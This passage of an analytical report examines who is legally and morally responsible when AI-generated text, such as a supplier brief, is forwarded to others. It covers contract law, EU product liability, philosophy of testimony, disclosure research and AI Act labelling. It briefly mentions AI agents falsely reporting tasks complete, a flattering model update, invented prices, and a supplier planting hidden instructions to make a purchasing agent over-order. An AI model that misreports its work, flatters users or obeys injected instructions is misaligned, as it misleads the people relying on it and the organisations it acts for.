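An AI agent may also deal directly with outsiders, who then rely on what it tells them. If the agent accepts an outsider's offer, the outsider may be able to enforce a contract against the agent's *deployer*, the organisation that put it to use. To enforce the contract, the outsider does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

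A company is bound by deals it authorised a human agent to make. It can also be bound by deals it did not authorise if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. An AI system is not a legal person, so it is not an agent in the traditional legal sense, but a court can similarly ask whether the company presented the system as able to make this kind of deal.

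Suppose a company limits its AI purchasing agent to orders of €100,000, and the agent orders €142,000 of steel. If the company has invited suppliers to take orders from the agent and never mentioned a limit, the supplier has a good argument that the order is binding. The argument is much weaker if every order form states that a person must approve anything above €100,000. It should fail if the supplier used hidden instructions to make the agent order more, because the supplier could not reasonably believe that the company had agreed.

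In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A federal law from 2000 adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither law settles when a modern agent has gone so far outside its instructions that its deployer should not be bound.

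Whittaker notes that the UK taskforce left contract formation out of its statement. English courts may look at *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had no right to cancel them. The court decided whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by looking at what the programmer had known. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but the programmer of a language model cannot predict each reply.

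Agents also make statements that are not offers. If the company's agent wrongly tells supplier B that the finance director has approved the supplier's quotation, supplier B might start production before there is a contract. It could then claim that the company had presented the agent as speaking for it. According to Freshfields, the taskforce considers it highly likely that developers or deployers are liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. A false report that a task is complete is hard to call unforeseeable, because agents have often made such reports in tests.

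### What the EU's product liability law leaves out

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems that people use online, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

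The directive allows an injured person to claim even if they neither bought nor used the product. One example is the patient whose AI-drafted medical note wrongly recorded that she was taking a blood thinner. If her family doctor renewed the prescription because of the note and she suffered a serious bleed, she might have a claim against the manufacturer of the note-taking system, although the hospital doctor was its user. She would have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the bleed.

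The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim under it, so the finance director's company cannot use it to recover the money it lost on overpriced steel.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers harm caused by believing false information. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held, under the previous directive, that the newspaper was not a defective product. A court might treat a wrong AI answer the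 same way, or it might treat the answer as evidence of a defect in the software that produced it. The second approach seems more sensible for a medical system whose purpose is to produce accurate notes, but the law is unsettled.

Financial losses in the EU remain mainly a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and then dropped it, as Mishcon de Reya notes. German courts sometimes let a third party benefit from a contract that was meant to protect them, such as a valuer's contract to produce a report for a lender. French law imposes a general duty to repair harm caused by fault and does not treat financial loss separately. The same forwarded brief could therefore lead to different results in Germany and France.

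The UK's strict product liability law is narrower than the new directive. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce thinks the UK law probably does not cover pure software or AI supplied as a service. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the law.

### The supplier example, party by party

In the original example, the analyst and the finance director work for the same company, and the company bears the loss. It could discipline the analyst, but suing an employee over a bad brief would be unusual and probably not worth the money. The legal tests matter more when the text passes from one organisation to another. Suppose the analyst works for an outside consultancy and the director forwards the brief to a partner company that also buys steel.

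The director's company has a contract with the consultancy, so it has the best claim. The consultancy must normally use reasonable care, and it would usually be responsible for an employee who used an AI assistant carelessly. The consultancy would struggle to argue that it had merely passed on AI text if its name was on the brief and the client was paying for its judgement.

The partner company has a harder case because it needs to show that the consultancy knew the partner would receive the brief and use it for a purchase like this one. An email in which the director told the consultancy "our partner will base its order on this too" would help a great deal, and a reliance letter would help more. If the consultancy knew nothing about the partner, the claim will probably fail in England and in most American states. The partner might claim against the director's company instead, but a covering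 note that the text was AI-generated and unchecked could defeat that claim.

Neither company is likely to recover from the assistant's developer, which made a general-purpose system with no particular reader or purchase in mind. If the analyst described the reader and the purchase in the prompt, the companies could argue that the developer had that information, but they would be asking a court to extend the law.

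Supplier A can usually insist on payment, because it did nothing wrong by receiving an order and its contract does not depend on whether the buyer reasoned well. If the buyer's purchasing agent placed the order within the authority the buyer appeared to give it, the buyer must pay even though the approval rested on a one-sided brief. But if supplier A's own chatbot gave the agent a false price, the buyer could compare itself to Moffatt. In that case a machine relied on the price, and it is unsettled how a court would decide whether a machine's reliance was reasonable.

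| Claim | England | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client against the consultancy | Strong, mainly in contract | Strong, mainly in contract | Strong, mainly in contract |
| Partner company against the consultancy | Needs a known reader and purpose | Similar under section 552, stricter in New York | Depends on the country |
| Partner company against a sender who labelled the text as unchecked AI output | Probably fails | Unsettled | Unsettled |
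| Either company against the developer | Unlikely to succeed | Unlikely to succeed | Not under the Product Liability Directive, otherwise depends on the country |
| Supplier A against the company whose agent placed the order | Probably succeeds, but little case law | Usually succeeds if the order is attributable to the company | Depends on national contract law |

All these claims are harder to establish if everything in the brief was true, because a careless misstatement has to be false or misleading. But a true list of supplier A's strengths can still mislead by what it omits. If the consultancy headed the brief "Supplier assessment" and left out that supplier B was cheaper, its client could argue that the heading led readers to expect a comparison and the text gave only one side. "The case for supplier A" would have been a safer heading, and would also have made it clear to the director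 that the brief was one-sided.

The claimant must also prove that the statement caused the loss. The company would need evidence that it would have chosen supplier B if the brief had been accurate, and that supplier B would have cost less in total. Small losses may never justify that effort. Wong doubts that an individual misled by ChatGPT would think it worth suing OpenAI, which is one reason the law on chatbots may stay unsettled for some time. Moffatt's claim was easier to bring and prove because the tribunal was inexpensive, Moffatt had a screenshot, and the airline failed to produce its own terms.

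## Who ought to answer for an AI output that has been passed on?

A partner company that bought overpriced steel because of a forwarded brief may have no legal claim against anyone, but its managers could still reasonably feel that somebody had let them down. Courts limit liability partly so that accountants and surveyors can afford to keep writing reports, which is a good reason for a legal rule but has little to do with who behaved badly.

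Answering for a text, in the moral sense, means owing its readers an explanation when it is wrong and accepting blame for mistakes one should have caught. The candidates are the sender, the reader, the deployer and the developer, and there is a case for each.

### Giving one's word

People tend to blame a friend who tells them the last train leaves at eleven when it actually leaves at ten. In 1946 the philosopher J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" to making a promise, because someone who says it carelessly can be responsible for the trouble that follows.

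Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, defends this idea by distinguishing telling someone something from merely asserting it within earshot. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he gives her answer no weight, she can feel slighted. She has no such complaint against a bystander who overhears her answer and ignores it. Hinchman argues that this is because she invited the man to trust her, and so took on part of the responsibility for what he came to believe. If he trusts her and she had no good reason for her answer, he can complain that she misled him.

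Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, gives a similar account, in which a speaker explicitly assumes responsibility for the truth of a statement and thereby gives the listener a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this the *assurance view* of testimony. (By "testimony" they mean anything people learn from what others tell them, inside or outside a courtroom.)

One argument for the assurance view is that listeners can pass the buck by referring challenges back to the speaker. In an example from Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony*, a friend called Frost says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If a listener repeats this and is challenged, they can refer the challenger to Frost instead of searching the shelves. The finance director can likewise tell the partner company that the analyst compared the suppliers, and the analyst must then produce the comparison.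 If the analyst can only reply that ChatGPT wrote it, they have given their word with nothing to support it.

This makes a strong case for holding the sender responsible, since only the sender chose to present those words to the director as advice. It also helps explain what is wrong with a one-sided brief in which every sentence is true. In an example from Nickel, Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are safe to eat. A device that read Serena's mind could tell him that she thinks they are safe by her standards, but his may be stricter after recent food poisoning. If Serena assures him that they are safe, she is supposed to take his standards into account. The assistant wrote its brief to fit the analyst's request. By presenting it to the director as advice, the analyst took on the job of making sure it provided the comparison the director needed.

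The main objection is that some senders never vouch for what they pass on. Nickel points out that a student who answers an exam question makes an assertion without expecting anyone to rely on it. Hinchman notes that a speaker can convey a claim without letting the listener treat it as something they were told. A sender who writes "Here is what the chatbot wrote, I haven't checked it" does this openly and has promised much less, though they must still point out anything they know to be wrong. They have also asked the reader to spend time on something they did not think worth checking, which colleagues resent.

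Someone who passes on an AI output cannot fairly wait to see how it turns out before deciding whether to answer for it. An analyst who would have accepted praise for a good brief on a steel purchase, for example, can't dismiss it as "only AI text" once the steel proves overpriced.

### Readers whom nobody addressed

The best-known objection to the assurance view comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging whether people are telling the truth. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, yet it is hard to see why your belief should be better founded than hers. The assurance therefore seems to add nothing to your reasons for believing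 the shop is open.

McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, replies that only the person addressed is entitled to refer a challenge back to the speaker. If someone questions Evelyn's belief, she has to defend it herself. Some experimental evidence suggests that people share this intuition, but Nickel thinks they may be responding to a concern about privacy, since demanding reasons from someone who was not speaking to you means admitting that you were listening in. Krista Lawlor thinks eavesdroppers have the same right to challenge a speaker as anyone else.

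Lackey's objection seriously weakens the assurance view as an account of why people are justified in believing what they hear, because Evelyn can learn just as much as you can. But the view may still be right about whom people can blame. If the shop is shut, you can complain to your friend, while it would be rather odd for Evelyn to do so.

Like Evelyn, the director was not the person the assistant was answering. The assistant was answering the analyst, but the analyst addressed the director directly. If the director then forwards the brief to the partner company with the note "this is why we chose supplier A", the director has given a new assurance and can't simply point back to the analyst. People who put a brief in a shared folder, unlike people in a private conversation, expect colleagues to open it, so a colleague who asks them to justify a figure is not intruding.

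### If only reliability matters

Other philosophers think assurances are irrelevant. *Testimonial reliabilism* holds that a belief based on what someone said is justified if the processes behind it usually lead to the truth. These may include how the speaker produces statements and how well the listener filters out false ones. Lackey's theory requires both a speaker whose statements preserve truth and a listener with appropriate reasons for believing them, according to *Learning from Words*, a review of her book in Philosophy Now. She also holds that people learn from a speaker's words, not from the speaker's beliefs. This suits AI outputs well, because a reader can ask how often such text is right without deciding whether a chatbot believes anything.

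Reliability matters even when an output happens to be true. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sanford Goldberg, Fred is normally honest but invents a story that Barney spent the day at a conference. Wilma believes him, and by chance Barney was there. Her belief is true, but she doesn't seem to know it. The director is in much the same position if the assistant guesses a steel price, the analyst doesn't check it, and the guess matches the invoice. Although the analyst will have to explain the price only if it is wrong, failing to check it is just as careless when it is right.

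Readers often can't judge for themselves whether a source is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who hears about the traffic on one road from Rebecca, who is reliable, and on another from Umar, who isn't. The listener has no reason to prefer either source, so it seems strange to say that they may believe Rebecca but not Umar. A director has the same problem with two equally polished briefs if someone has checked only one of them, and can solve it only by asking the senders.

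Reliability also doesn't establish who should answer when something goes wrong. A thermometer can be highly reliable, but nobody holds it responsible for a wrong reading. The two approaches do support each other in practice. Nickel notes that speakers who know they can be held to account have a reason to say only what they can justify.

DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), concludes that language models can be credible experts under the right conditions but not credible ordinary testifiers under any of the three main theories of when to believe a speaker. If so, a reader needs some assurance beyond the output itself, and a sender who has checked the text is the obvious person to give it.

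### Is AI-generated text testimony?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people shouldn't share AI text as if someone had written it. Its main reason is that readers care about the thinking that produced a text as well as the words. They want to ask the author what a term means, what else the author considered, and which parts the author doubts. They also keep track of who has been right before, which works only if authors stake some of their reputation on what they publish.

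Readers also need to trace claims back to their origin. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David is relying on one accuser, not two. AI text often repeats what many sources appear to agree on without naming any of them, so a reader may never find out whether those sources all relied on one.

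TsviBT argues that a sender who hasn't investigated something surprising in an AI text doesn't know enough to post it, and that a sender who has investigated it could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, TsviBT sees little reason to post it.

Some readers rejected the premise that there is no mind behind AI text, but one commenter pointed out that the argument doesn't need it. Even if a language model has a mind, its text is not the sender's testimony, just as a colleague's letter would not become my testimony if I signed it unread.

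A better reply is that some text is useful whatever produced it. One commenter compared a 2,000-digit number that disproves a conjecture in arithmetic with first-person accounts of human rights abuses, supposedly gathered from Vietnam veterans. Anyone with a computer can check the number, so it is just as valuable if an AI found it. The accounts are worthless if no veteran gave them. A supplier brief contains both kinds of claim. "Supplier A charges €710 a tonne" can be compared with an invoice, but "we have found supplier A easy to work with" is only worth something if somebody has worked with them. If the assistant made up the second sentence, checking every price would not reveal that.

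Others replied that much AI text is joint work. TsviBT asks senders to share the prompt instead of the output, but the useful part may have come out of a long conversation that a reader could not reproduce from a single request. Some people who understand a subject also cannot write about it well, particularly in a second language, so the second part of the dilemma does not always hold. An engineer who has tested a steel beam may know exactly what the report should say and still write a clearer one with an assistant's help.

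The most important reply for responsibility is that a sender can adopt AI text as their own. People have long put their names to speeches and articles that ghostwriters drafted, and the public holds them to the contents. TsviBT partly accepts this and says the objection weakens as a person changes the text more. But the amount of rewriting seems a poor measure of whether someone can vouch for a text. An analyst who checks every price in a brief and changes nothing because they are all correct is in a much better position to vouch for it than one who rewrites every sentence without opening an invoice. Rewriting matters more for opinions and reasoning, because someone who has worked through an argument in their own words is more likely to notice if they disagree with it.

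### LessWrong's rule for AI text

LessWrong's moderators have tried to turn these ideas into a rule. The original *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from March 2025, allowed AI help if the person posting had added significant value and would vouch for everything in the text. It suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words, enough to read the text several times and edit it heavily. It also told people to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later judged that this last requirement amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

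LessWrong's current rule, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), requires writers to put large language model (LLM) output in a visually distinct block that names the model, or in a collapsible section. Whether text counts as LLM output depends mainly on who chose the words.

| How the text came about | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| AI wrote it | Yes |
| AI wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
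| A person wrote it and AI substantially revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and AI lightly edited it | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with AI's help | No, unless it borrows the AI's wording |
| Computer code | No |

Software rejects posts that score above a set threshold for unlabelled AI text, including posts by established users. The older page, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, now refers readers to the new rule but adds that first-time writers may not use AI text at all.

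Under this rule, the analyst would put the assistant's case for supplier A in a labelled block and write their own recommendation outside it. The director could then see which words were the analyst's own but, as with any disclosure of AI use, still wouldn't know what the analyst had checked. The analyst might have verified every figure in the block, or repeated one of the assistant's mistakes in their own words outside it.

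Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected to the rule in the comments on the announcement. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has an AI system turn it into prose, and edits the result. Nanda thought labelling such posts as AI output would probably put readers off, and suggested a statement that the author stands by the piece as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, including many well-regarded users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they meet it. The moderators decided that Nanda's posts didn't need labels, and that light editing of dictated text doesn't count as AI output.

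The moderator's doubt is a serious problem for the idea that a sender can adopt AI text. People who skim a fluent draft can sincerely believe they agree with all of it, and discover they don't only when someone asks why they are confident about a particular paragraph. This is anecdotal evidence from one forum, but it suggests that "I stand by this" is worth more from a sender who can describe what they did to check.

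Programmers have adopted or discussed similar rules. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a collaborative coding project, keeps AI text out of the main text of discussions unless the writer labels it and sets it apart. In *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a contributor to the Swift programming language's forum expected the official policy to allow AI help as long as people take personal responsibility for the result. The contributor also warned that AI can "launder misinformation". Most people would feel they were lying if they invented evidence to win an argument, but they may not feel that way when they paste in evidence that a chatbot invented.

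### Forty minutes or twelve and a half hours

There is also a practical case for making the sender check the output. Gwern argues in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that writing a comment should never take its author much less effort than reading it takes everyone else. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question, so a sender who neither checks nor selects what it produces gives readers nothing they could not have got themselves.

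Suppose the analyst's brief is 2,000 words long. At LessWrong's original pace of one minute per 50 words, checking and editing it takes 40 minutes. Thirty colleagues receive it, and each would need 25 minutes to check it without the prompt. Together they would spend

$$30 \times 25 = 750 \text{ minutes},$$

or 12.5 hours, almost 19 times as long as the analyst. They would also duplicate one another's work, since the thirtieth reader to find a wrong price learns nothing that the first could not have told everyone.

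The analyst's check saves time even if most of the thirty readers would not have checked the output themselves. If just two of them did, they would spend 50 minutes between them, compared with the analyst's 40. With a single reader, it is quicker to leave the check to the reader, who needs only 25 minutes. The argument for having the sender check must then depend on the quality of the check. The analyst knows that the request was to make the case for supplier A, which the director cannot learn from reading the output.

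Lawyers and economists sometimes call the person who can prevent a harm with the least expense or effort the "least-cost avoider", but that ability does not by itself make someone responsible. Supplier B could confirm its own prices in a few seconds, but it owes the director nothing if it doesn't. The analyst is different because they can check easily and also chose to send the brief.

### When the reader should check anyway

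The reader bears responsibility because the reader makes the decision. The director knows how much money is at stake and what the company will use the steel for, and the analyst may know neither. A sender's excellent reputation isn't always enough to justify trust. Nickel gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose colleagues and doctoral students believed what he told them about his studies. In 2011 it emerged that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Nickel concludes that in fields with high standards, such as science, people should make substantial independent checks and not simply accept a colleague's authority.

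The objection is that this can be too much to expect of readers. Stapel's colleagues had little reason to suspect him at the time, and the director can't check a cheaper quotation that the brief leaves out. If every reader had to verify everything, there would be little point in asking an analyst for a brief.

A rough calculation helps to show where the line falls. Let $p$ be the chance that a serious error remains in the text, $d$ the chance that the reader would catch it, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $c$ the cost of the reader's time. A check is worth making when

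$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose one brief in ten contains a serious error and the analyst's check catches 80 per cent of these errors, leaving a 2 per cent chance that a brief still contains one. If the director's check takes 25 minutes, costs €25 and catches half of the remaining errors, it is worth its cost when an error would cost more than €25 / (0.02 × 0.5), or €2,500.

| Situation | Chance of a serious error | Chance the reader catches it | Loss above which the check pays |
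|---|---|---|---|
| The sender has checked | 2% | 50% | €2,500 |
| The sender has checked and the reader is an expert | 2% | 80% | about €1,560 |
| Nobody has checked | 10% | 50% | €500 |
| The sender checked for a different use | 10% | 50% | €500 |

If choosing the wrong supplier would cost the company €20,000, the director should spend the 25 minutes even after a careful analyst has done the same. For an order of printer paper, the director can reasonably trust the analyst.

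The last row covers uses that the sender didn't foresee. Suppose the analyst compared prices for steel fencing, and an engineer finds the brief and uses it to choose steel for a footbridge. The analyst's work on prices doesn't show that the steel is strong enough, so the brief is effectively unchecked for this use. The engineer is also the only person who knows about the footbridge, so it is hard to blame the analyst if the bridge sags.

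These figures are invented and may overstate the value of a second check, because the errors the analyst misses are probably the harder ones to see. If the director would catch just a tenth of them, the second check is worth its cost only when the loss from an error would exceed €12,500. It is therefore most useful for readers to check what the sender could not easily check, such as whether the brief suits the reader's purpose.

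A reader who skips an obviously worthwhile check deserves some blame, but that doesn't excuse the sender, who invited the reader to trust the text.

### What deployers and developers control

A developer's decisions affect every document its model helps to write, while senders and readers deal with one document at a time. Developers decide how readily a model agrees with its user, whether it marks a persuasive brief as one-sided, and where it puts its warnings. It makes little sense to ask millions of users to correct the same tendency by hand if the developer can reduce it once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Developers also make money from writing assistance and know that people use it for emails and reports, so they should expect the text to reach other readers.

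However, a developer does not know that a particular director exists. The analyst's request was legitimate, and a one-sided argument is useful to someone preparing for a debate. A developer that had to answer for every later use might fill each answer with warnings meant for people other than the user, which would annoy users and lead everyone to ignore the warnings.

The objection holds for individual uses but not for recurring faults. If a developer's tests show that its model often invents prices when asked for a supplier comparison, the developer should fix the problem or warn people about it, even if it doesn't know who will read the next comparison. But if the model wrote exactly what an analyst asked for, and the analyst removed the heading "The case for supplier A" before passing it on, the developer has little to answer for.

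Deployers are often better placed than developers to foresee who will read an output, and they have more power than an individual employee to change how people work. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking system chooses which doctors use it, how much time they have to review notes, and what happens when they report a mistake. The company in the supplier example could require a comparison with at least one other supplier before anyone approves a purchase.

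The deployer's best defence is that it set sensible rules and somebody ignored them. Judge Neals's ban on AI research in his chambers shows the weakness of this defence, because he had announced it only verbally. A rule protects readers only if the people who write for them know about it and have time to follow it. A manager who demands more AI use and faster reports can't put all the blame on an analyst who didn't check.

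### The nearest person to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen when people and automated systems share control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, and 228 people died. Many accounts concentrated on pilot error, although the automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

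A doctor who signs AI-drafted notes can end up in a similar position. Suppose a hospital's system produces 30 notes of 400 words each in a shift. At 50 words per minute, reviewing them properly would take eight minutes per note, or four hours in total, but the hospital allows one minute per note, or half an hour. If a patient then receives a drug she stopped taking in March because of an error in a note, the doctor will be blamed, because the record shows the doctor's signature but not the manager who set the schedule.

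This is a difficulty for the assurance view. The doctor signed the note, and the family doctor who read it was entitled to take the signature seriously. But the doctor may have had no practical way to review the notes and still see the patients. It seems fair to say that the doctor owes the patient an explanation and a correction, while most of the blame belongs to the hospital for asking for signatures it had made meaningless.

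The idea of a moral crumple zone can also excuse too much. A person near a failure is in one only if they had little real control over it, and nothing stopped Amir Mostafavi, the lawyer in *Noland*, from reading his AI-enhanced briefs before he filed them. Two useful questions are whether the person had time to check and whether they could have refused to sign without risking their job.

### When everyone is responsible

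The most plausible answer is to divide responsibility among the candidates, because each controls something different. But each may then leave the checking to the others. The analyst and the director may also both assume that the company wouldn't have bought an assistant that makes up prices.

Suppose an analyst who expects no further check catches 80 per cent of the errors in a company's briefs. The company then makes the director responsible for a second check, and each of them relaxes and catches only 50 per cent. Even if they miss errors independently, together they catch only 75 per cent, so the briefs contain more errors than when the analyst alone was responsible.

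Blaming the developer more does not mean blaming the sender less, and part of the problem is that people often assume it does. Compensation has a fixed total, because a company that lost €200,000 should not recover €300,000, but blame has no such limit. If the developer knew that its model invented prices and the analyst knew that nobody had checked them, each behaved badly regardless of what the other did.

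It is better to divide responsibility by task than by percentage. The sender answers for whether the text is accurate and fairly presented for the purpose they sent it for. The reader answers for whether it suits any other purpose and whether the stakes call for a further check. The deployer answers for giving both of them the time and information to do this, and the developer answers for faults that recur across many users. Each can fail at their own task even if the others do theirs.

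An agent pipeline may have no human sender. LessWrong requires AI agents that post there to work with a person who puts substantial thought and time into the text and vouches for the result, except when an agent has little-known information that it has good reason to believe would substantially improve humanity's future. Few companies could have a person give that much attention to every message between their agents, and most of those messages don't need it. But someone will spend money because of the final recommendation. If the company has replaced the analyst with four agents, it has also removed the person who would have vouched for the recommendation to the director, and whoever decided to replace the analyst should be ready to answer for the recommendation instead.

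## What would make an AI output safer for later readers to rely on?

The finance director still has to decide how far to trust the supplier brief, whoever is responsible for it. The director doesn't know what the analyst asked for, how old the prices are, where they came from or whether anyone checked them. Each of the usual remedies provides only some of this information.

| Measure | What a later reader learns | Who must act |
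|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | That AI helped write the text | The sender or publisher |
| Signed metadata or a watermark | That an AI system produced the words, if the mark survives | The company that provides the system |
| Verification record | Which claims somebody checked, and against what | The sender |
| Link to the conversation | The request and the earlier messages | The sender, if the platform allows it |
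| Self-contained text | The question, date, sources and doubts | The developer, or a user who asks for it |

### Does an AI label improve a reader's judgement?

Most research on disclosure is about how readers feel about the person who discloses. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that, for several kinds of work, people who admit to using AI are trusted less. The study included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Changing the wording of the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a feeling that using AI was not a legitimate way to do the work.

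Staying silent is also risky, because people are trusted even less if someone else later exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. But this risk may not be enough to make them disclose. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, people still lose less trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. That chance is probably much lower in an office, where colleagues rarely ask. An analyst who discloses AI use therefore loses trust that a silent one usually keeps, even after checking every price.

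*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, reports that only some AI disclosures lowered trust. It describes a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news.

Readers should be wary of a draft that nobody has checked, so lower trust isn't necessarily bad. A label improves judgement if it reduces trust in wrong text more than trust in right text. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured this difference for warnings and two other changes to AI advice. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. In the logic task, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

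One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The results below cover only the logic questions where a participant's own answer had differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
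|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio. Highlighting and implied answers made people follow wrong advice less often. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the three improved the ratio significantly in the jar task.

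Those participants were users, not third-party readers. Like the director, they could not ask follow-up questions, but they had read the question and worked out their own answer. A warning to "verify" is less useful to a director who has done neither. The analyst may also delete a disclaimer at the end of an answer, and Bo and colleagues warn that people can learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

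However, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI to complete tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

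More specific information seems to make an AI output safer to rely on. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors in three fields. Cited sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An analyst who writes "I checked supplier A's price but not supplier B's" therefore probably helps the director more than one who writes "AI helped with this" or adds "please verify", which colleagues resent.

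### What EU law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label text that AI has generated or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines define publishing as making a text available to a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated readers. This can include investor information on a listed company's website, but not documents on a company's internal network or a consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law. The supplier brief would almost certainly need no label, whether the analyst worked for the director's company or for an outside consultancy.

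Publishers can also leave off the label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially reworks the text after the review. Amir Mostafavi's briefs in *Noland* would not qualify for this exception, because only AI systems had checked the final versions.

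To use the exception, publishers must do much of what later readers need, but readers can't see whether they have done it. An unlabelled article may come from a human writer, an AI system with a careful editor, or a publisher that ignores the law. Publishers must make it easy to find contact details for whoever is responsible, so readers can at least ask. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, does not require publishers to document each review.

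About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part about marking AI outputs. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate in July, but Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* says that signing it does not conclusively prove compliance. Breaking the transparency rules can cost a large company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

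Article 50 also requires companies that provide AI systems to mark outputs in a way that software can detect. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another's.

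Messages that only machines read don't need marks. The agents in a four-agent pipeline could therefore pass unmarked text to one another until the last one wrote to the director. Reed Smith reports that even the final text may be exempt if the company does not intend to share it outside, runs the system in a controlled environment and guards against foreseeable misuse. But an agent that deals directly with people must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. This would help a supplier who receives its order.

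### What survives copying and editing

*Provenance* is information about where a text came from and how it has changed. One way to record it is *signed metadata*. When an AI system exports a PDF or Word document, it can attach a note that AI generated the content, perhaps with the system's name and the time. The software computes a short string of characters from the content and the note, then signs that string with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and whether the content or the note has changed since. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, interprets the EU code as referring to two existing formats for such information, C2PA and CAWG.

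When someone copies a paragraph out of the document, the note is lost because plain text can't store metadata. Companies that sign the code must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, but an analyst can lose it unintentionally by pasting a paragraph into a brief.

A *watermark*, by contrast, is a pattern in the words themselves. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it often has several reasonable choices for the next one. In one common method, a secret key splits the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the system leans towards one half. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a text has $n$ tokens and $g$ of them are favoured, its score is

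$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

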